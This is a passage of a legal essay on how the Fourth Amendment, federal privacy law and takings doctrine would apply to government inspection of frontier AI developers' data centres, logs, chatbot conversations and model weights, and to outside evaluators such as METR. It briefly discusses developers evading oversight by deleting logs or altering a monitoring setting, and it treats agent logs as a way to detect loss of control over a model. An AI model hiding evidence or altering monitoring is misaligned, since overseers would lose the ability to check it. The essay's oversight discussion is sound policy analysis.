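The state's inspection rule was only three years old, but the Court considered the business a new branch of the junk trade, which New York had inspected without warrants for at least 140 years. It also counted 38 states with similar laws. Having decided that the industry was closely regulated, it set three conditions for inspecting one without a warrant:

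1. The government must have a substantial interest behind the regulations.
2. Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulations work.
3. The inspection programme must be certain and regular enough to do the job of a warrant.

The third condition is that the law must tell owners what inspectors may search and limit the inspectors' discretion. New York's law met this condition because it allowed visits only in business hours and covered only vehicles, parts and the records that dismantlers had to keep. The Court did not object that the inspectors were police officers or that they might discover crimes.

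### Patel: the exception narrows

Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' names, addresses, cars and payment methods, and to show the register to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused risked six months in jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down this inspection requirement by a 5–4 vote but left in place the duty to keep a register.

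The majority's main objection was that owners had no opportunity for precompliance review, in which a neutral decision-maker examines a demand before the owner faces a penalty for refusing. The justices thought this would be easy to provide. An officer could demand the records with an administrative subpoena, a simple form that requires no evidence of a violation. An owner who objected could ask a judge to cancel it, and an officer who suspected tampering could guard the register until the judge ruled. The justices wanted to reduce the risk that officers would use inspections to harass owners. Otis had accused Ware of harassing Justice Walley in much the same way.

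The city also claimed that hotels were closely regulated. The majority replied that in 45 years the Court had recognized only four such industries: liquor, guns, mining and junkyards. Hotels had to pay taxes, post their rates and keep clean, but so did many other businesses. Running a hotel was also not inherently dangerous. Even if hotels had qualified, the ordinance would have failed the *Burger* test because it did not limit which hotels the police could check or when.

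Justice Scalia argued in dissent that the search was reasonable because it was so limited. The police could look only at the register and could not enter any private part of the hotel. He was right that they would see little, but the ordinance would also have let an officer return to the same hotel every night.

### Recent fights over the exception

Scott Johnson trains bird dogs on his homestead in Kansas, where state inspectors could arrive unannounced and charge $200 if nobody made the property available for inspection within 30 minutes. A trial court dismissed his challenge to these inspections, but the Tenth Circuit revived it in June 2024. The appeals court named four factors for deciding whether an industry is closely regulated: its history of warrantless inspection, how extensive and intrusive its regulations are, whether other states or the federal government have similar schemes,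 and whether the industry would threaten the public if left unregulated. The court found only nine states that allowed comparable surprise inspections of boarding or training kennels.

Johnson won after a trial in June 2025, in a ruling reproduced in animallaw.info's *Johnson v. Smith* (2025). Judge Kathryn Vratil found that these kennels were not closely regulated, and that the inspections would have failed the *Burger* test anyway. Kansas had been able to seek administrative warrants since 2012, and a judge there can issue a warrant in 15 minutes or less, but the state had never used one for a routine inspection. Vratil permanently barred surprise routine inspections of these kennels without a warrant. Inspectors may still come with an administrative warrant, after a complaint, or with the owner's consent.

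In a 2025 Texas case, immigration officers applied for an administrative warrant to search locked rooms at a business and arrest people living in the country unlawfully. Magistrate Judge Andrew Edison refused on May 27, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. A federal appeals court had approved such a warrant in 1981 for a raid on a restaurant company, but employers then faced no penalty for hiring unauthorized workers. They have faced criminal penalties since 1986, so Edison considered the search "inherently criminal" and said the officers needed a criminal warrant. He also found the request far too broad, since it would have let them look anywhere in the business for anyone they believed to be in the country unlawfully. He refused a second, similar application on June 9.

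The Texas ruling is hard to reconcile with *Burger*, in which the Court accepted a New York inspection scheme that helped the police find stolen cars. One difference is that the Texas officers were looking for particular kinds of offenders from the start, whereas the New York law set up regular checks on a trade. The Texas ruling also came from a magistrate judge, so it does not bind other courts.

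*Wheely v. New York* may be the most important pending case for AI because it concerns a standing demand for data. New York City requires companies that run black cars, a kind of pre-booked hire car, to send it monthly records of each trip's time, pickup point and destination. The rules require an address or coordinates precise to about three feet, according to Wheely's *Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2026). Wheely, a car-booking company that advertises its privacy, sued in February 2026.

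Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the city on April 10, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026). She held that the industry was closely regulated and that the rules passed the *Burger* test. She added that even if the industry were not closely regulated, companies could get precompliance review by suing the city in state court.

Wheely has appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York. It argues that its industry is not inherently dangerous, and that the city could use the length of drivers' shifts to check whether they are too tired, without knowing where every passenger went. Wheely also says the city has admitted giving trip data to other government bodies 42 times, 13 of them without a subpoena or warrant.

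The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports Wheely. Its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that precompliance review is supposed to let a company dispute the scope of a particular demand, and that a rule requiring all the data all the time leaves nothing to review except the rule itself. It adds that if the mere chance to sue satisfied the Fourth Amendment, every such lawsuit would fail because it could be filed. This is a strong objection to McMahon's fallback argument, though it does not affect her finding that the industry is closely regulated. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the Chamber's *Wheely USA, Inc. v. New York* (2026).

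Some businesses concede that they are in a closely regulated industry, as Maine lobstermen did in their unsuccessful challenge to the tracking of their boats, according to the Maine Department of Marine Resources' *Brief in Opposition* (2026).

### Is frontier AI closely regulated?

The best argument for treating frontier AI as a closely regulated industry is that it may be dangerous. The Tenth Circuit read *Dewey* to mean that an industry posing a substantial new threat can count as closely regulated even if it has no history of inspection. It reasoned that people who do dangerous work should expect inspectors. California, New York and Illinois already regulate frontier developers because of catastrophic risks.

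AI rules also differ from the general business rules in *Patel* because they single out a few large developers. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed that federal law provide for embedded evaluators, so Anthropic, at least, could not easily claim that it never expected outside inspection.

However, under the existing rules, developers can mostly expect paperwork and, in Illinois, private auditors. The Tenth Circuit asked whether a trade's regulations would put its owners on notice of unannounced inspections without a warrant, and nothing in the three state laws does that. Congress could not solve this just by passing an inspection clause, because courts disregard the disputed clause when they decide whether an industry is closely regulated. Otherwise, any inspection law could be used to justify the inspections it authorizes.

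The comparison with nuclear power is also weaker than it first appears. The Court mentioned nuclear power as an example and did not rule on inspections of nuclear plants. Those plants need a federal licence to operate, but AI developers can train a model without one. Mining was already one of the country's most hazardous industries when the Court decided *Dewey*, while the worst harms people fear from AI have not happened.

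The importance of danger depends partly on which circuit hears the case. The Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits treat it as one factor among several, while the Eighth seems to require it. None of the four has held that danger alone is enough.

The government would also have to define the industry carefully. The Fifth Circuit refused to treat charter boats as part of the general fishing industry, because the law regulated them separately and they did only a tiny share of the fishing. A court might likewise accept that training frontier models is dangerous without accepting that data centres are. Most data centres do ordinary work, and some that frontier developers use belong to cloud companies with many other customers.

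Under today's rules, a court would probably decide that frontier AI is not closely regulated. A detailed federal law on security, testing and incidents could change that, because in *Dewey* the Supreme Court gave more weight to how thorough and regular the regulation was than to its age. The number of states with similar laws would then matter less, since the Tenth Circuit also counts federal regulation. But Congress could not be sure that courts would agree, since Judge Vratil's 2025 ruling still listed only the same four industries as closely regulated.

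Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, daily fines for refusing a request could begin before any neutral review. If frontier AI is not closely regulated, *Patel* gives developers a strong argument against those fines. The government could reply, as McMahon held in *Wheely*, that a general right to sue is enough. Adding a review procedure to the bill would be much safer than relying on that reply.

### Would AI inspections pass the Burger test?

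Even if a court did treat frontier AI as closely regulated, an inspection law would have to meet all three *Burger* conditions.

The first requirement is the easiest to meet. Preventing mass deaths is a substantial interest, but the government also has to show that regulating this industry would help. In Johnson's case, Kansas's stated concern for animals was not enough, because the state had no evidence that training kennels mistreated them. Congress could point to the Hugging Face break-in and to the harm a thief could do with stolen model weights. It would have more trouble justifying inspections meant to protect "healthy labor markets", one of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's concerns, because an inspector would learn very little about jobs by walking through a data centre.

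The second condition is harder to meet, because the government must show that it needs to inspect without a warrant. A developer could hide some things within minutes by stopping a training run, deleting logs or changing a monitoring setting like the one METR found at Anthropic. This makes AI records more like guns or stolen car parts than like a building's wiring. Other things are much harder to hide. For example, a developer could not remove thousands of chips from a data centre while an inspector waited to enter.

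But an inspector can surprise a company and still have a warrant, because a judge can issue one before the company knows about the visit, as the Court said in both *Barlow's* and *Patel*. The Tenth Circuit therefore wanted evidence that warrants would not work in practice, such as owners refusing so often that inspectors could not keep up with the applications. It cited a case about precious-metal dealers in which only one dealer in three years had refused to show an inspector its records. With only a few frontier developers to inspect, a court could probably handle every application.

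The government's best answer is that the Court deferred to Congress on this question in *Dewey*. If Congress held hearings and found that even a short delay would let developers destroy evidence, a court might accept that finding. The court might also ask why the agency could not get a warrant before setting out.

The third condition depends mostly on how Congress writes the law. The mine safety law set the number of visits and the standards that inspectors would check. Kansas's kennel inspection law also passed, with visits every 15 to 24 months for kennels with good records and more often for those that had failed. By contrast, a cannabis inspection scheme failed because it gave officers too much discretion, according to *Court rules cannabis inspections violated Fourth Amendment* by Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates for businesses and welcomed the result.

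An AI law could follow the mining model by listing the sites, the hours, the number of visits and the equipment or records that inspectors may examine. The permanent federal examiners proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation would be a less familiar case. A company would always know they were coming, so their visits would not be random, but Congress would still have to define the scope of their work, including what they could look at once inside.

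### An unannounced visit to a data centre

Suppose a statute let a federal inspector enter "any premises of a frontier developer at any time" and examine anything relevant to safety, with a fine of $1 million for each day of refusal. An inspector without a warrant arrives at a developer's data centre at ten one night and asks to see the server halls, access records and engineers' messages. The manager refuses, and the fine starts the next morning.

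If the court decided the industry was not closely regulated, the company would probably win under *Patel*, because it had no chance to challenge the demand before the fine began. If the industry was closely regulated, the company would still have a good case under the third *Burger* condition. The clause would let the inspector choose any site, hour and subject, which is even more freedom than the Los Angeles police had with hotel registers. Even if the government called the subject "safety", the manager would hardly know which rooms or files were off limits.

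The inspector would have a stronger case if someone were stealing model weights from the building at that moment. She could then argue that it was an emergency, without relying on the blanket clause.

Suppose the statute requires two inspections a year of every registered data centre where a developer trains frontier models. Inspectors may count the chips, check the physical security and compare the company's computing records with its reports to the government. The agency draws up a schedule and takes it to a judge without telling the company. The judge checks that the statute covers this site, that the site is due for inspection under the schedule and that the proposed search stays within the law. She does not ask whether the developer has done anything wrong. She then signs a warrant naming the building, the daytime hours, and the equipment and records that the inspector may examine.

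The inspector can still arrive unannounced, but the manager can now read in the warrant what she may inspect. If she asks for the engineers' messages, he can point out that the warrant does not mention them. The agency could demand the messages separately with a subpoena, which the company could challenge before handing anything over. If the data centre belonged to a cloud company, the warrant could also bar her from other customers' machines.

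An inspector who finds signs of a crime during a visit cannot simply keep searching for more. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), a case about a suspicious fire, the Supreme Court held that investigators who find probable cause of arson need a criminal warrant for further access to gather evidence for a prosecution. An AI inspector who came to count chips and found evidence of deliberate sabotage would probably need a warrant to search further too.

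## Are logs and model access protected like premises?

An official who wants engineers' messages or a model's logs can order the company to send them without visiting the building. The Fourth Amendment protects "papers" as well as houses, but courts make it much easier for agencies to demand business records than to enter a building. The rules for demanding records were made for requests that a company can read, dispute and answer once. They are harder to apply to a permanent feed of data, or to records full of other people's conversations.

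### Demands for documents

The Supreme Court set the modern rule for subpoenaed records in *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946). The official who enforced the federal wage law had subpoenaed records from newspaper publishers to find out whether the law covered the publishers and whether they had broken it. The publishers called this a fishing expedition, but the Court held that there had been no actual search, and at most a "constructive" one, because nobody had entered their offices. The official needed a purpose that Congress had authorized and a request for relevant documents that was not excessive, but he did not need probable cause.

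In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier ruling about their prices. The Court said an agency could investigate "just because it wants assurance" that the law is not being violated, provided its demand was within its authority, reasonably definite and reasonably relevant. It warned that a demand could be so sweeping, and so unrelated to the inquiry, that it would exceed the agency's power.

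James Otis would have objected to this standard because nobody has to swear to a suspicion. But under a subpoena, unlike a writ of assistance, the company searches its own files, so the official sees only what she asked for. The company can also object before handing anything over. An agency usually has to ask a court to enforce its subpoena, and the judge can narrow or reject it. A householder whose home was searched under a writ could sue only afterward.

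The relevance requirement is a weaker protection than it sounds, because judges measure relevance against the agency's own description of its investigation. If the subject is "AI safety", almost any document inside a frontier developer is relevant.

The FTC's subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, which it confirmed in mid-October 2026, concern possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios (October 2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, it demanded that Anthropic executives testify, which would let it ask about things that nobody wrote down.

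In a consumer protection case, the FTC's formal order is a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. A commissioner has to sign it, and it must state what conduct the agency is investigating. The company can ask the commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it.

The FTC can investigate unfair or deceptive practices, so it can ask whether a company's public statements about safety were true. Incident reports and internal test results are directly relevant to that question. A demand for every conversation users had with a model last year would be much harder to justify. The FTC's demands are broad, but they concern a specific subject, and a judge can review them, which Paxton's writ did not allow.

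### A feed that never stops

A regulator might prefer a developer's systems to report to it automatically. The closest precedent is the First Circuit's *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025), which concerns a Maine rule requiring lobstermen with federal permits to carry a tracker that reports the boat's position once a minute. The tracker stays on even during personal trips. When the boat is docked or moored, it reports only every six hours, according to the Maine Department of Marine Resources.

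Maine conceded that the tracking was a search, partly because the state was putting a device on private boats. The lobstermen conceded that theirs was a closely regulated industry, so the three-part *Burger* test applied. Frank Thompson, the only lobsterman who appealed, tried to withdraw that concession, but the First Circuit would not let him.

Thompson also argued that the tracking rule was a modern version of the writs of assistance and therefore unreasonable even if it passed the *Burger* test. The court answered that in a closely regulated industry, a search that passes the test is reasonable. It did not compare trackers with writs.

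Thompson then argued that Maine did not need such intrusive tracking, because it could have required fewer reports or tracked boats only when they were fishing for lobster in federal waters. The court replied that Maine had to show why it needed to search without a warrant, but not that it had picked the least intrusive method. Maine did have a reason to require reports every minute, since the states' fisheries commission had found that rate necessary to tell fishing from travelling.

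The judges found it harder to decide whether the rule limited officials as a warrant would. The trackers search constantly, but they are on every boat, so inspectors have no discretion over whom to search. The court upheld the rule largely because the devices "relay time and position data only", not everything that happens on board.

An AI law could fit that reasoning if it required a meter that reported how much computing power each data centre was using. A law that required a live copy of the logs would not fit, because logs record what the company's agents and users did, which makes them much closer to a recording of everything on board.

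Developers would also refuse to concede what the lobstermen conceded, and would demand precompliance review under *Patel* instead.

Thompson asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Maine chose not to respond to the petition, and the Court then asked it to (Supreme Court docket, *No. 25-1105*, 2026), which suggests that at least one justice was interested. The Court declined the case on October 5, 2026, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman* (2026), so about 1,200 lobstermen must keep their trackers. The refusal does not decide whether the First Circuit was right, and it binds no other court.

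Thompson's supporters made arguments that would also apply to AI. The Liberty Justice Center's *From Traps to Trackers* (2026) described the boat tracking as broader and more invasive than the writs of assistance, although the group withdrew its brief two weeks after filing it. The comparison is fair on duration, since the tracking is continuous and a writ did not keep an officer in the cellar all day. But an officer with a writ could open chests and single out a personal enemy, which a tracker cannot do.

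The Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* warns that any agency could now copy Maine's scheme in any closely regulated industry, which is the more serious worry. The First Circuit stressed how little data the trackers collect, but its ruling on the choice of method gives agencies wide latitude to collect data more often than they need to.

### Keeping logs and reading them

California requires licensed gun dealers to run video and audio recording systems in their shops. The recordings are meant to help prevent and investigate theft, illegal purchases on someone else's behalf and other gun crimes, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Ninth Circuit Victory*. Dealers and gun rights groups called the recording requirement a continuous search without a warrant.

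The Ninth Circuit rejected that claim in *Richards v. Newsom* on August 27, 2026. It reasoned that the state had not searched anything because it had not intruded on the shops or obtained the recordings. The court also rejected the dealers' claims under the First Amendment and the Takings Clause. Gun dealing is a closely regulated industry, but the court's reasoning about searches does not depend on that. Requiring any other business to keep records should therefore not count as a search either, until the state obtains them.

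In Maine, by contrast, the boat's data goes to a database that regulators use. Both sides in *Thompson* treated the tracking as the search. The First Circuit noted that another appeals court, in a case about truckers' electronic logs, had focused instead on when an official examines the data. Courts have therefore not settled when the search happens, though they would have little trouble deciding this for records that stay on the company's own computers.

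Congress could use this distinction by requiring developers to keep the logs of their internal AI agents for a year, with heavy penalties for deleting them, and requiring officials to get a subpoena or a warrant to read them. The duty to keep logs would probably not count as a search. It would also weaken the case for surprise inspections, since developers would have less chance to delete evidence.

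A duty to keep records can discourage speech even if nobody ever reads them. At the Ninth Circuit hearing in February, Judge Kenneth Lee called the requirement to keep a year of audio "troubling", according to Bloomberg Government's *California's Gun Dealer Recording Law Divides Ninth Circuit* (2026). Customers talk about politics in gun shops, and he said they might hold back if they thought the government could have "a year's worth of everything you say", as Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit takes aim at California gun dealer surveillance law* quotes him. Lee later dissented in part from the ruling.

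The same objection applies more strongly to a chatbot. A duty to keep logs would also stop a company from protecting its users by not holding their data. Google protected its users this way in July 2025, when it moved their location records from its servers to their phones and could no longer give the records to the police. A law that covered only internal agents and tests would avoid most of this problem.

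### Are conversations with a chatbot private?

For decades, people had little constitutional protection for information they gave to a company. In the 1970s the Supreme Court ruled that customers could not object when the government obtained their bank records or the phone numbers they had dialled, because they had voluntarily given it to the bank or phone company. Under this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, an AI developer's users would have no say over what the government did with their conversations.

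The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of robberies had no warrant when they ordered phone companies to hand over records of where Timothy Carpenter's phone had been. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that the records revealed far more than a list of phone numbers and that nobody could live a normal life without creating them.

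The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and the police had no suspect. They obtained a "geofence" warrant, which ordered Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first gave them unnamed data on 19 users. The police then asked for nine users' locations over a longer period, with no limit on area, and finally for the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

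On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled that the police had conducted a search. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to matter. Justice Elena Kagan answered that the Fourth Amendment's protection does not depend on how much officials learn, and that a short time limit offers little protection when they can pick any hours from a database of everyone's movements. She called such access "a virtual panopticon". The same reasoning would apply to a regulator who promised to read only a small sample of a developer's logs.

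Kagan also rejected the third-party argument, reasoning that users had not really shared their movements with Google just by using their phones. She compared the location records to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are stored on Google's servers.

Conversations with a chatbot fit that description well. A user can usually reread and delete them, and they may contain a draft letter, a medical worry or a confession. But *Chatrie* was about location data. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought Google searches and Amazon purchases still fell under the third-party doctrine, and someone could argue the same about questions typed into a chatbot. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) treats warrants for search terms as an open question, but says the ruling casts "serious doubt" on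 the doctrine for digital information. The better view is that users' conversations are protected, because they resemble private papers much more than dialled numbers.

### Was the geofence warrant a general warrant?

Chatrie called the first stage of the search an "unconstitutional general warrant" because it covered everyone near the credit union. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the court of appeals without deciding whether he was right. The court of appeals must determine whether each stage was specific enough and supported by probable cause, so it is still unsettled whether a geofence warrant can ever be valid.

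Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled at least the second and third stages unlawful. The warrant let the police choose which users to investigate further and gave no criteria. The police had first wanted more data on all 19 users and cut the list only because Google insisted. Jackson called this a "roving commission", much the same complaint that colonial judges had made about writs of assistance.

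An order for a month of a chatbot's logs would be much broader than this warrant. The police were investigating a crime at a known place and time, and they got three names. A safety regulator who copied the logs would get the conversations of millions of people whom nobody suspected of anything.

The Supreme Court's rulings in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* were about whether a search had happened, and reading someone's private papers is a search even when the reader works for a safety agency. The regulator could answer that both were criminal cases, which is the reason the First Circuit gave for refusing to compare the lobster trackers with *Carpenter*. But the purpose of a search affects what the agency must do to make it reasonable, which is where it matters that inspectors looking for safety problems do not usually need probable cause.

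Even the exception for closely regulated industries might not justify warrantless inspection of user logs. A company that trains frontier models may have accepted close supervision by entering the industry, but someone who asks its chatbot about a rash has not.

### Whose right is it?

Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so people generally cannot object to a search of somebody else's papers. Alito relied on this rule when he dismissed the point that the geofence also covered a church, since Chatrie claimed no privacy there. The hotels in *Patel* likewise defended their own right to keep their registers private, not their guests' rights.

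A developer could object that a demand for logs was too broad or revealed its own business information, but it might not be able to raise its users' Fourth Amendment rights. The users could raise those rights, but they would probably never hear of the demand.

The First Amendment may fill part of this gap. On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held that First Choice Women's Resource Centers could go to court over a government subpoena for its supporters' identities. The gun dealers' lawyers cited this ruling to the Ninth Circuit in their letter *Citation of Supplemental Authority* (2026). The ruling concerned who may sue and did not establish that such subpoenas are unlawful. The comparison is also weaker for a chatbot's users, who are customers rather than members of a group. Congress could settle the matter by letting developers object on their users' behalf or by requiring notice to users.

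A single demand in a private lawsuit can already expose many people. In late 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the *New York Times* and other publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations for their copyright case, with identifying details removed. Removing names helps, but people often identify themselves in what they type. In *Chatrie*, the first two sets of data had no names either, and the Court still found a search.

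### What federal privacy law adds

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 may protect conversations even where the Constitution does not. It generally bars companies that carry or store the public's electronic communications from disclosing their contents, and it sets out what the government needs in order to obtain them.

The Act lets the government get some older messages with a subpoena if it notifies the user. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) the Sixth Circuit held that the government needs a warrant to make an email provider hand over a customer's messages, and large providers have insisted on one since. Civil agencies such as the FTC cannot get criminal search warrants, so the Act is a serious obstacle when they want to read users' messages.

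It is uncertain whether the Act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it for email and for companies that stored or processed other firms' data. A chatbot company arguably processes data for its users, but the Act protects the contents it holds only if the company is not authorized to access them to provide other services. If a company uses conversations to train its next model, the Act might not protect them. An ordinary consumer could then have less protection than a business whose contract forbids training on its data.

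The Act has exceptions for user consent and for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, so a developer could pass on a conversation about an attack that seemed imminent. The Act would not protect logs of a developer's agents working on the developer's own tasks, because those logs contain no customer messages. They may be the most useful logs for checking whether a company has lost control of a model.

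A state inspection law could not override the Act, but Congress could amend it. If Congress did so, the users' constitutional rights would remain.

### Is a query to a model a search?

An official who opens an ordinary account and questions a public model sees what any customer could see, so this is almost certainly not a search. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a detective who walked into an adult bookshop and bought magazines had not searched it, because the shop had invited the public to do the same.

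An unreleased model is different, because the company keeps the public from using it. If a law forced the company to let an official query the model, a court would probably treat this as a search, much like entering a locked storeroom. Asking only a few questions would not change that, since the Supreme Court repeated in *Chatrie* that an officer who "barely cracks open the front door" is still searching.

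The case for protecting model weights is even stronger. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but not the reasoning, would have asked whether the data was one of Chatrie's "effects". He thought it was, because Chatrie could edit it, delete it and keep others out. A developer has the same rights over its weights. Gorsuch also cited a Colorado ruling that police had interfered with a man's possession of his search history by copying it. On that reasoning, copying weights could be a seizure even though the developer still has the original.

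However, a regulator could demand the weights as it would demand a document. This request would satisfy *Morton Salt* more easily than a request for all emails about safety, because it would name one set of files that are plainly relevant to an inquiry into what the model can do. Particularity stops officials from rummaging, but it does not protect the weights, which are the company's most valuable possession and the easiest to describe.

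### Could forced disclosure be a taking?

The Fifth Amendment gives developers another argument, because it requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection covers trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to sell pesticides. Federal law then let the agency use the data to assess competitors' products and publish some of it.

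Whether this was a taking depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. The law guaranteed confidentiality between 1972 and 1978, so using or disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. The Court found no taking of data submitted after 1978, because Monsanto knew that the agency might use and disclose them and chose to submit them anyway in exchange for permission to sell its products. Where there was a taking, Monsanto could claim compensation but could not stop the disclosure.

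An AI law could follow the later version by telling developers in advance what officials would do with their secrets. But developers do not currently need a federal licence to sell models, so the government would have to explain what developers would get in return. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit, and contrasted raisins with dangerous pesticides. The government would argue that frontier models are more like dangerous pesticides than raisins.

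Publishing a company's secrets is riskier for the government than reading them. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state their ingredient lists and allowed the state to publish them. An agency that examined weights on the developer's computers and kept no copy would leave the secret intact, so the company would have a weak claim.

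A standing right to enter raises a separate takings question. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organizers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. But it said that ordinary health and safety inspections would generally not be takings, especially where the government requires them in return for a permit. An AI inspection law would probably not be a taking if officials came to check safety, though a right for them to occupy a desk indefinitely would be a harder case.

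Compensation would be little help to a company if someone stole its model weights from a government computer. The company might struggle to show that the government, rather than the thief, had taken anything, and no payment could make the weights secret again. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information without legal authority, but that does not stop a hacker. Requiring officials to examine the weights on the developer's premises would protect the company better than a right to sue afterwards.

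## Do consent and private auditors avoid the objection?

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, and it allows a search that the owner freely permits. A regulator might therefore get access to an AI developer without a warrant by persuading the company to agree or by leaving the inspection to a private auditor.

### How evaluators got desks at Anthropic

Outside evaluators began with short assignments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the AI agents they used internally. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to the raw text those models wrote while reasoning. METR's *Updates* also lists an October report on a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, run by one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee.

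In September Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators continuously and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk backed the idea, but by mid-October OpenAI had announced no plan of its own, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Six METR staff now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It does not pay METR, which takes no donations from AI companies or their staff. By contrast, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

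METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic has given up the right to veto them. Anthropic can still make METR remove information in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of model architecture. According to Dmytro Sizov's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

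The terms for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) were looser in practice and let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers that much of the supporting evidence was missing.

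Critics think the arrangement is too weak. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Karpf (2026) responds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that those examiners are there only because the government requires it.

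Anthropic can ask METR to leave, which is almost the reverse of the complaint against writs of assistance. That makes METR a poor substitute for a regulator, but it also means the Fourth Amendment does not apply, because a private group working at a company's invitation, for its own purposes, is not conducting a government search.

### When does consent count?

The law of consent matters once officials themselves ask for access. In *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973), police officers stopped a car in California and asked a passenger, the owner's brother, whether they could search it. He agreed, and they found stolen cheques. The Supreme Court held that consent must be voluntary in light of all the circumstances, though the person need not know that he can refuse. The government must show that nobody coerced him, openly or by an implied threat.

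Giving way to a claim of legal authority is not consent. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), officers told a grandmother that they had a warrant to search her house, and she let them in. The Supreme Court ruled that she had not consented, because the officers had in effect told her she had no right to refuse. A Boston householder who opened his door to an officer with a writ was in the same position.

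An owner can also consent to only part of a search. In 1766, Daniel Malcom let customs officers look around his house but refused to unlock part of the cellar. A modern court would respect that limit if the officers were relying only on his consent. A developer could let officials test a model but not read employees' messages.

The developer may not be able to consent for its users. In *Stoner v. California* (1964), a hotel clerk let the police into a guest's room, and the Court held that only the guest could give up his rights. If courts decide that conversations with a chatbot belong to the user in the way *Chatrie* suggests, a developer that offered them to the government would be in much the same position as the clerk.

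### The pressure on developers in 2026

In June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models by using export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Trump had invited companies to submit new models for government review only ten days earlier. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 at first, at the government's request.

Officially, access is voluntary and no licence is required, although Conner thinks the arrangement amounts to licensing in practice. On September 9 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework for the reviews. They used the official term "voluntary" in their letter, but warned that the process carried "the power to deny or restrict" public access.

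Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, describes the system as government by phone call. The White House indicates what it wants, and the companies are too cautious to test what would happen if they refused. He doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic would risk their planned stock market listings by suing, or that Meta or xAI would risk their relations with the administration.

A developer that sued could reasonably argue that its consent was not free. The Commerce Department had just shown that it could take a model off the market, and it also houses CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models. Because the framework is secret, a company cannot easily tell what would happen if it refused. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to pursue a claim that New York's financial regulator had pressured insurers into dropping the group, partly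 through official "guidance". That case was about free speech, but it shows that judges will consider whether a polite request carries a threat.

The government would answer that these companies are rich and have good lawyers, and that officials may warn people they will use their lawful powers. The order of events in June does not prove that the Commerce Department was punishing Anthropic for withholding access. Some companies also want more outside scrutiny. Amodei has asked Congress to write embedded evaluators into law.

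Anthropic's invitation to METR therefore looks voluntary, even if public pressure encouraged it. Handing the government an unreleased model soon after the June episode is a much closer case. Whether it counts as voluntary would depend on what officials said in private, which no court will examine if Leicht is right that nobody will sue.

### Can the government make access a condition of a licence?

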